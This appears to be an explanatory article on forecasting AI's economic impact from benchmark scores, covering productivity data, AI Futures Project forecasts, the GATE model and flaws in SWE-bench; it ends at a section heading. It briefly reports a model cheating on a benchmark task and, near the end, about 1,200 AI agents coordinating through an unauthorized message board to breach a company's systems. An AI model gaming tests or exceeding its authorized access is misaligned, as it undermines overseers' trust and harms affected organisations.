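# Inferring real-world AI impact from benchmark scores, and the critics of that inference

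## From test scores to predictions of economic change

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. Many forecasts of what AI will do to jobs, output and economic growth start from benchmark scores, because new scores come out often and keep rising. In 2026, frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, closed much of the gap to a perfect score on some very hard tests. But economists who looked for AI's effects on firms and on national productivity found little, or disagreed about what they had found.

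One of the hard tests is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model scored 62.7% under the standard set-up. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for keeping track of a long session. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organization METR, reported that the skills that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

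The economic half of the puzzle concerns productivity, which is output divided by input, usually hours of work. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports official figures showing that output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours at 0.1%, so output per hour grew at about 3.6%. That growth reflects everything that changes output per hour, from new machinery to the business cycle, so AI's share has to be estimated separately. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think that share is small so far and that the recent pickup in US productivity mostly reflects causes older than the spread of generative AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but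 89% of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the past three years. However, the survey closed in January 2026, before most of that year's models came out.

Other evidence suggests a larger effect. In *The AI productivity boom has begun*, the columnist Andy Mukherjee describes a paper by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists, who inferred AI's effect from share prices. They estimate that between November 2022 and December 2025, AI raised the market's valuation of software-engineering productivity by the same amount as a permanent 32.6% increase in that productivity would have. The estimate reflects what investors expect, and nobody has yet measured the work itself.

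In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, that models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed and found it very confusing that models did well on hard "evals" (tests of this kind) while their economic impact seemed "dramatically behind". He described a programmer asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes and introduces a second bug. When told about the second, it apologizes again and brings back the first. This is an anecdote, with no count of how often it happens, and the models of late 2026 may do it less.

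Sutskever offered two guesses at the cause. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, may leave models too narrowly focused. Or companies may choose the training tasks by taking inspiration from the evals they want their models to do well on. If models also generalize poorly from what they practice, such training would produce models that do better on tests than in real use. He compared them to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming. He and Patel both expected a classmate who does well after 100 hours to have the better career. Sutskever still expected strong economic forces to spread AI through the economy and people to feel its impact.

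### Six steps from a score to the economy

To predict economic change from a benchmark score, a forecaster has to assume that the score reflects ability on real tasks, that this ability produces work other people accept, that the work saves time, that the time saved leads to more valuable output, and that adoption spreads across the economy. The forecast depends on these assumptions even if the forecaster doesn't state all of them.

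The score might come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs collected from public software projects. The system being tested is usually an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to open files, edit them and run the program. It decides what to do next, often for many rounds without human input. An automatic grader, a program that checks answers without human judgment, then runs tests on the repaired code and records a pass or a fail. An agent that passes on 80 out of 100 bugs scores 80%.

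Now suppose a firm sells payroll software. The software has bugs too, but nobody picked them to suit a test. A report may consist of one customer's complaint that a payslip looks wrong, the code may have grown for fifteen years, and the firm has no ready-made tests that define a correct repair. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats even inferring developer productivity from coding ability as difficult. It quotes Kumar and colleagues (2025), who write that the gap between benchmark performance and usefulness across the whole of software development "remains largely unexplored". In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam attributes part of the gap to how people build tests. A benchmark needs answers that a machine can mark right or wrong, so its makers end up selecting tidy tasks, even within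 computer science.

Even if the agent repairs the payslips, the firm's senior developer may send the repair back because it duplicates existing code or will make next year's tax update harder. Someone responsible for the product has to accept the work, and that person considers more than test results.

An accepted repair saves time only if describing the problem and checking the result took less time than doing the job by hand. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports a European Central Bank survey of June 2026 in which 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more. Those who reported no increase most often blamed the time they spent checking and correcting. But people can misjudge their own speed, and those who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not. Randomized trials address this by using chance to decide which people or tasks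 get AI, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to AI. The results of these trials vary. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* lists a study in which programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished one well-defined task 55.8% faster. It also lists a 2025 METR trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on familiar work, although METR's later data suggested a speed-up.

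The payroll firm's gain from a saved hour depends on how the developer uses it. The developer can build a feature that customers will pay for, polish something that nobody uses, or go home. If a tax specialist has to approve every release and has time for only one a month, faster repairs will wait for her approval. Her approval is then a bottleneck, a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the total gain. The Decoder also describes an experiment with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 companies. Active users of an AI tool spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers saw no clear sign that the time went into other tasks. Spending less time on email benefits the workers, but it does not show up as output.

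Finally, one payroll firm cannot change a national statistic. Many firms have to buy the tool, learn to trust it and rearrange their work around it, a process economists call diffusion. The number of users is a poor measure of how far diffusion has gone. More than two thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Let the payroll firm have 100 bugs, each of which takes a developer three hours by hand, or 300 hours in all. The agent that scored 80% on the benchmark finds a working repair for 60 of them, and the senior developer accepts 40. An accepted repair costs one hour of human attention and so saves two. Each of the other attempts wastes half an hour of checking, after which a person does the job anyway. If *a* is the number of accepted repairs, then

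hours saved = 2*a* − 0.5(100 − *a*) = 2.5*a* − 50.

With 40 accepted repairs, the firm saves 50 hours, a sixth of the time it spends on bugs. If bugs take up a fifth of its developers' working time, the firm saves 3.3% of that working time. The score of 80% therefore translates into a 3.3% gain in one department. This figure doesn't account for what the saved time was worth or how many other firms have the tool.

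The same formula also gives reason to doubt that the gain will stay that small. Below 20 accepted repairs, the agent takes more of the firm's time than it saves, and a sensible manager would switch it off, so years of progress could pass without showing up in the firm's accounts. Between 40 and 90 accepted repairs, the number accepted slightly more than doubles, but the saving grows from 50 hours to 175. Later steps need not all shrink the effect either. Once repairs take little time, the firm may fix hundreds of small faults that it used to leave alone, and a count of hours saved on the old workload would not include the benefit of those repairs.

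### Three objections that sound alike

Critics of inferring economic impact from benchmark scores make at least three different claims. Some say that scores are no evidence about economic impact. Others say that scores are evidence, but that forecasts based on them are too large. Still others say that such forecasts may be right about the size of the change but wrong about when it will happen. Someone who accepts only the third claim should still prepare for a transformed economy.

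Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, comes closest to claiming that benchmark scores are no evidence of real-world impact. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he writes that evaluating a model "doesn't tell us if products are useful". An AI system can pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. His complaint is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. He still assigns benchmarks to the stage at which researchers invent new methods. For later stages, he wants studies of how much a product helps its users, then surveys of adoption, then economic indicators. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes much of the uncertainty about AI's impact to a mismatch between benchmarks and economic tasks. This is an objection to the current choice of tests, which a better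 choice could meet.

The strict form of the claim would be false if people did better work with more capable models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) defends this part of the inference with an experiment that relates a model's capability to the speed and quality of professionals' work with it on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. Such an experiment can support the inference from more capable models to faster or better work on a task, but it cannot show what a firm does with the gain.

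Naam argues that the forecasts are too large. He criticizes METR's time horizon and the forecasts that extrapolate from it. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. One such forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that defends the boldest form of the inference. Naam compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He writes that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extended METR trend implies. He still calls the capabilities impressive. His evidence comes from two companies, and he notes that Anthropic has not released equally detailed data.

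Economists also disagree about the size of AI's economic effect, for reasons that have less to do with tests. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula for AI's effect on productivity, but Acemoglu's forecast is much lower because the papers make different assumptions.

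People who otherwise disagree about AI share doubts about when its economic effects will arrive. Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades, and points to the electrification of factories, which required changes to organizations and business models. Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting productivity effects are likely, with most of the labor-market transition still ahead. The executives who saw no effect in the past three years expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average over the next three. Mukherjee recalls economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains from computers came in waves, long after the first investments.

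Small measured effects in 2026 are compatible with all three claims, so productivity figures for a single year are not enough to distinguish them. Whether a forecast was too large or merely too early becomes clear only over time, because the economy should eventually catch up with an early forecast, while an overestimate leaves a gap that persists or widens. The Decoder points out that many companies do not directly measure productivity in knowledge work, so poor measurement could also explain some of the gap.

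Forecasters have to make predictions before they know whether the gap will close or widen, and they have no tested way to convert capability into economic change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a model of the whole path with validated parameters among the things the field lacks. For now, forecasters have to either choose a number for each step or use a single trend that doesn't estimate the steps separately.

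## How forecasters convert capability into predicted impact

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, listed the steps between a benchmark and real work and assigned a number to each. In August 2026 it extrapolated three individual trends instead.

### Benchmarks and gaps

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses the step-by-step method to forecast when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run thirty times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, each working thirty times as fast as the best engineer. The forecast therefore concerns work inside a few AI companies. *AI 2027* extends it to the wider world by assuming that such coders greatly speed up AI research.

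Lifland and Jurkovic start with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks such as writing training scripts and making code run faster. They kept five of its seven tasks, dropping one because models could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reliably cheated at it. The median human scored 0.66 after eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic call the benchmark saturated at 1.5, which they take to be about the best human's level, and a curve fitted to past record scores reaches 1.5 in 2026.

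They then asked what a system with that score would still lack. They identified seven gaps, each ending in a milestone harder than the one before, and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives medians in months, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Gap | What the system must newly manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
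|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take a person about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
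| Specialization | The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Thirty times as many agents, each thirty times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. These sums are only a rough guide, because the simulation adds whole distributions rather than medians and shortens the total on the assumption that AI will increasingly speed up AI research.

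Some of these numbers are based on data. For cost, Lifland could use measurements by the research organization Epoch AI, which found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. But most of those measurements came from question-and-answer tests, so he had to adjust them for long tasks.

The feedback-loop estimate rests on much less evidence. RE-Bench lets an agent check its score at any time, and Lifland guessed that removing such help would set progress back by 1 to 18 months. He guessed that this was 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by 2 to 10, although 5% would call for 20. Then he guessed that the earlier milestones would already have closed 50% to 90% of the gap. He had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, combine the ranges, and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months as roughly right. Jurkovic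 calls his own number mostly an intuitive guess. In METR's data, he found that performance on messy tasks lagged behind performance on tidy ones by 15 months for shorter tasks and 7 months for longer ones. His median is still only 3 months, partly because he expects the earlier milestones to have closed about half the gap.

FutureSearch had a better reason for its longer estimate. In the RE-Bench experiments, agents consulted the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about 3 times for human experts. An agent that gets its results by trying things and checking the score could do much worse without one, as at the payroll firm, which has no ready-made tests.

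*Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch roughly accepted the date at which models would saturate RE-Bench. It disagreed about what comes afterwards, which put its median arrival date for superhuman coding at 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Within a month, Lifland changed the model in response to criticism, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change concerned diminishing returns to research effort, and none of the changes he lists came from a new test result.

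*Comments on AI 2027* quotes a more basic objection, that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps once a system has crossed the ones they listed. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, but concedes that people once made this mistake about chess. The last row of the table does allow for undiscovered gaps, but neither Lifland nor Jurkovic gives a reason for the number in that row, and FutureSearch repeats its reasons from the feedback-loop row. If the objection is right, this number may matter more than any other in the forecast, even though it has the least support.

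### Three trends in place of a list

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update forecasts a slightly different milestone, the "Automated Coder". A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project estimates when this will happen using three "anchors": time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. For each anchor, it estimates the current level, the growth rate, and the level that would correspond to an Automated Coder. This last level, which nobody has observed, is what converts capability into impact.

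The project concedes that it is unclear how long a time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. METR calculates this horizon from success rates on tasks that people have timed. In 2025 Lifland estimated that a horizon of ten years of human work would be enough, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He set the requirement so high partly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties found in real work. The ends of that interval are about 14 doublings apart, which is more than five years of progress at the 4.5-month doubling time he and Jurkovic assumed for early 2025. Even a perfect forecast of the trend would therefore leave the date of reaching the required horizon very uncertain.

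The project now prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI raises the speed of software engineers at AI companies. Its simple version assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If *u* is the present uplift, *u*\* the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder and *d* the doubling time in months, then

months remaining = *d* × log₂((*u*\* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028.

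The present uplift is in dispute. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. That figure comes from a METR study whose results METR thinks are too low. Responses to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff had a geometric mean of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives almost 45 months and one of 4 gives about 13.

The growth rate relies even more on staff self-reports. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, implying that the extra speed doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. However, the 1.25 is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 is a geometric mean, so part of the increase may come from the change of measure. The project agrees that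 staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this would distort the doubling time only if the bias were growing. That is correct if staff exaggerate the extra speed by the same proportion each time. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is longer, partly because he defers to colleagues who think growth is slower.

A reader's comment under the update questions the required level of 20. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding work instantly and people have to do the remaining 5%. The engineers then finish projects twenty times as fast, but the company still needs them to finish any project. A high uplift alone therefore doesn't show that the people are dispensable. The project handles this in its full model by assuming that the curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do eventually passes 100%, because it seems unrealistic to the project that some important tasks would always need people.

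The third anchor is revenue. In the discussion of the project's previous update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one suggested sign of an approaching Automated Coder was that AI for coding was about to earn more than all software engineers combined. Revenue has an advantage over a test score because customers who keep paying have usually decided the product is worth something to them. But the project has to guess how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. It also acknowledges that revenue depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

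All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the three calculations share one model of how computing power and algorithms will improve, and the same few people guessed the inputs. They say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

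### Checking the revenue rule

The revenue anchor includes a rule that outsiders can check against actual results. According to the AI Futures Project, the revenue of the leading AI developer, whichever company that is at the time, has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

The record score on the index rose 6.6 points, from 154.7 in December 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026. Under the rule, revenue should have grown by a factor of 10^(6.6/15), or about 2.75. Anthropic's stated run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, went from about $9 billion to over $47 billion by May, a factor of more than 5. The extra month explains little of the difference. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and another month at that pace would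 raise the expected factor only to about 3.3.

Whether this contradicts the rule depends on which company was leading. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $20 billion, more than twice Anthropic's $9 billion. If Anthropic had taken the lead by May, the leader's revenue had grown from about $20 billion to $47 billion, a factor of about 2.4, which is a little below what the rule implies. Five months of one company's revenue is weak evidence in any case, and some of Anthropic's growth may have come from customers who switched from a rival, which would not mean that AI had become more useful overall.

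The project also departs from the rule. It assumes that the index is rising by 15 points a year, which under the rule implies that revenue should grow tenfold a year. Its median for the current growth rate is lower, at five- to sevenfold, because it expects a slowdown soon. That adjustment may well be sensible, but it replaces the observed relationship with the forecasters' judgment.

### GATE, a model of the whole economy

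Unlike these methods, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) presents a model, built at Epoch AI, that predicts national output. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which together determine "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment in AI.

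The conversion from capability to impact is the step from effective compute to the share of tasks. Let *C* be the effective compute behind the most capable system, *T* the amount at which AI can do every task, and *f*₀ the share of tasks automated at the start. Automation begins to rise when *C* is Δ factors of ten below *T*. Between that point and *T*, the share of tasks that AI can do is

*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (1 − log₁₀(*T*/*C*) / Δ).

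If Δ is 4, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start, and if Δ is 8, another eighth. Acemoglu's formula, Hulten's theorem, doesn't need such a curve because it starts from cost savings on today's tasks.

Erdil and colleagues chose the shape of this curve for simplicity, not on the basis of benchmark results or observations of anyone's work. They obtain *f*₀ by finding the share of automated tasks at which the model's spending on computing, as a share of GDP, matches the real figure. Users can vary *T* and Δ over wide ranges, and Erdil and colleagues say there is very little evidence for setting such parameters.

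Another parameter, ρ, governs how much the remaining human tasks hold back total output. The more negative it is, the less a surplus of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. In an example from *GATE*, labor is spread evenly over all tasks and then becomes unlimited on a third of them. With ρ at −0.5, output rises by a factor of 2.25. Considering the labor input alone, the general formula is (2/3)^(1/ρ), which gives about 1.9 at the default ρ of −0.65, and 1.08 (ρ = −5) and 7.6 (ρ = −0.2) at the ends of the range open to users. The same progress in AI can therefore have a small effect or a very large one, depending on ρ. The default comes from studies of how easily capital can replace labor in the economy as a whole, but Erdil and colleagues apply it to the different question of how easily one labor task can replace another.

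By default, the model also lets people move instantly from automated tasks to the ones that remain. In the payroll firm, a developer with no more bugs to fix could start approving tax changes the same day, and the tax specialist would be much less of a bottleneck. Erdil and colleagues call this setting relatively aggressive. The only alternative they offer is the opposite extreme, in which nobody ever changes task.

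In GATE, a single planner seeks the greatest benefit for the population and automates a task when doing so is possible and worth the cost. The model has no competing firms that must each decide to buy AI and learn to use it. Adjustment costs slow the construction of data centers and other capital, but reorganizing firms takes no time. Other simplifications lower the result. For example, the model leaves out AI's contribution to research in other fields, which the paper says may make its economic estimates too conservative. GATE is useful for finding out which assumptions lead to fast growth, but it provides little evidence that those assumptions are true.

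### How the forecasts have fared

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the *AI 2027* scenario, and found that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, but the project rejected that method because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

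*AI 2027* and a separate survey of forecasters both overestimated a benchmark score and underestimated revenue, which doesn't fit the idea that forecasters get scores right and then exaggerate their effects. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the bug-fixing benchmark, by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of the year was 88%, and the result was 81%. Some forecasters had expected fast progress because AI companies work specifically on that benchmark. The survey's respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

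But revenue measures what customers spend, and the prediction closest to useful work did worse. The AI Futures Project found that the speed-up of AI software research was behind schedule, mainly because the project had overestimated the speed-up at the start. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had assumed for the beginning of the scenario.

Benchmark forecasts have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert on the panel it surveys had underestimated benchmark progress.

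By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Part of the rise may come from no longer counting the scenario's old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, which had been too optimistic. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland still puts his own forecast later than the model's, to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He did the same in 2025, when his model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder and he chose 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth.

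## What a benchmark score measures

Forecasts based on benchmark scores depend on those scores reflecting ability at the work the tests resemble. Four common problems can keep a high score from reflecting that ability. The model may have seen the test items in training. The items or the grader may be faulty. The test may cover too little of the work, or its tasks may leave out the circumstances in which people do it. These problems don't all bias the score in the same direction.

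### Methods and applications

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from progress in applications. A method is a general technique, such as the large language model, and an application is a product that people use to get something done. In an example from the online law journal Jotwell, building the next version of a language model is progress in methods, while using it to power a better legal research tool is progress in applications. Benchmarks measure methods, but Narayanan and Kapoor think people often misread them as measuring applications.

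Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the bar exam, which people in the United States usually have to pass before they can practice law. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this score is very weak evidence of its ability to practice law, because the exam gives a lot of weight to legal knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and much less to skills that are hard to test in a standardized format.

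The same exam can still be a reasonable test for people. Someone who has learned enough law to pass has usually acquired other skills too, so the score is evidence of abilities the exam doesn't test. A language model may have the knowledge without those other skills. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, exam builders try out candidate questions on samples of human students. The evidence about what a score means therefore comes from people and may not carry over to a model.

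Narayanan and Kapoor claim that this is part of a pattern, in which the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the complex work of a profession. For example, sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more, but that work is harder to score because good lawyers can disagree about strategy. They give other examples, mostly from law and programming, but don't estimate how strong the pattern is.

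Forecasts about AI can also depend on test performance. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasters gave a 95% chance that AI would reach parity by 2040. Even if that forecast is correct, it may be weak evidence about jobs.

### Test items seen in training

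SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench, has 500 problems from public software projects. Each consists of a real bug report and the code as it was before a programmer fixed the bug. The fix is also public, so it can end up in AI companies' training data. A model that has memorized the fix can pass without being able to repair an unfamiliar bug.

To check whether this had happened, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark, varying its approach over 15 turns. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for one task from the task's ID number alone.

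OpenAI first became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a setting with a particular name that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score. The total effect could be larger, because memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect models' exposure to it during training, and has stopped reporting scores on it. Its evidence shows that some of the answers were in the models' training data, but not how much this contributed to the record score's rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months.

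A leaked answer can badly distort a test. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The test data therefore contained a clue that would not be available when the tool was needed.

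### Faulty items and graders

OpenAI also checked whether flaws in SWE-bench Verified explained the models' remaining failures. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of these problems (59.4%).

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the repair. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not requested. One problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one, and models that correctly fixed that bug still failed.

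Flaws like these make a score understate ability. A model that solved all the other problems on SWE-bench Verified and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. The forecasts for 2025 in *AI 2027* (85%) and Epoch AI's survey (88%) were both higher, so a model could have reached them only by passing some of the flawed problems, by luck or from memory. Flaws in the benchmark, rather than slow progress in AI, may therefore explain at least part of the forecasters' error.

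The audit could not show whether other tests were too lenient, because OpenAI left out the problems that models pass. Lenient tests inflate scores and are most likely to be among those problems.

OpenAI at first recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic coding tasks, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of memorized answers. After OpenAI audited that benchmark too, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

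This time the reviewers did find lenient tests. The most common problem the engineers named was insufficient testing, in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An incomplete repair can pass on such a task. Separately, even a complete repair might not satisfy the project's maintainers.

The record score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 72.6%, so the best model must also have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. With the engineers' higher count of about 34%, that minimum rises to about 14%. Some of these passes could be due to lenient tests or lucky guesses about what a strict test required. A score of 80% could therefore overstate or understate how many such tasks the model can do. Broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise, however,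 because they account for at most 34 of the 57 points even if the best model passes all of them and the earlier model passed none.

### Narrow coverage

A benchmark with sound items can still leave out most of the work people do. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks, totaling 72,342 tasks, with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of each benchmark's tasks to fields of work and to skills. Human reviewers checked 90 matches and agreed with about nine in ten.

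Most of the tasks were in the computer and mathematical field, which employs 7.6% of US workers, and they mainly involved programming. Other fields where work is largely done on a computer received little attention.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

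The benchmarks also concentrated on two skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues estimate that these account for 3.1% and 2.4% of US employment, weighting each occupation by how important the skill is to it. Few tasks involved interacting with other people, although most jobs require it. Like Naam, Wang and colleagues think benchmark makers favor tasks that are easy to check.

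These shares show where the evidence is thin, but they don't show that models are worse at legal or managerial work. Wang and colleagues note that better programming could speed up work in other fields, since software is useful in most of them. Counting tasks also gives equal weight to a task that every AI company reports on and one that hardly anyone uses.

### Tasks without an organization around them

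Suppose two companies have merged, and someone in human resources has to determine the official service dates of a group of employees. The calculation is easy with the right facts. But the staff handbook may contradict the merger agreement, an outside consultant may know which one applies, and some of the information may be confidential.

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is for someone who already has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from having to get these things from other people or fit the work around what they are doing. The payroll firm's agent would face organizational difficulty if a correct repair depended on a tax rule that only the specialist knew.

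They then looked for organizational difficulty in 522 prominent benchmarks, drawn from two public indices, notable conference papers and AI companies' reports on their own models. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, read the papers and looked for six kinds of organizational condition, including scattered information, limited authority and conflicting interests. It had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

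Only 118 of the benchmarks, or 23%, were described as including any of the six conditions, and about half of those were described as including just one. GDPval, a benchmark built from paid professional work, was not among the 118, because the AI works alone and receives all its materials at the start. Benchmarks that included these conditions usually did so in a simple form. Of the 66 that made information hard to obtain or reconcile, only 4 included colleagues who held some of it.

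The gap is shrinking. Only 1 of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 had a paper claiming an organizational condition, compared with 42 of the 129 published in 2026. Barres and colleagues caution that part of this rise reflects which benchmarks the indices track. Their method may also miss conditions that a benchmark contains but its paper doesn't describe.

The survey covers what benchmarks contain, so it can't show how well AI copes with organizations. τ²-bench, a customer-service test in the survey whose development Barres led, gives some reason to doubt that it copes well, because agents succeeded substantially less often when they had to guide a simulated customer through a task than when they acted alone. But Barres and colleagues also point to an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board and breached the systems of the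 AI company Hugging Face. These agents had at least some ability to organize work among themselves, which most benchmarks would not have measured either.

### Whether economic benchmarks measure something different

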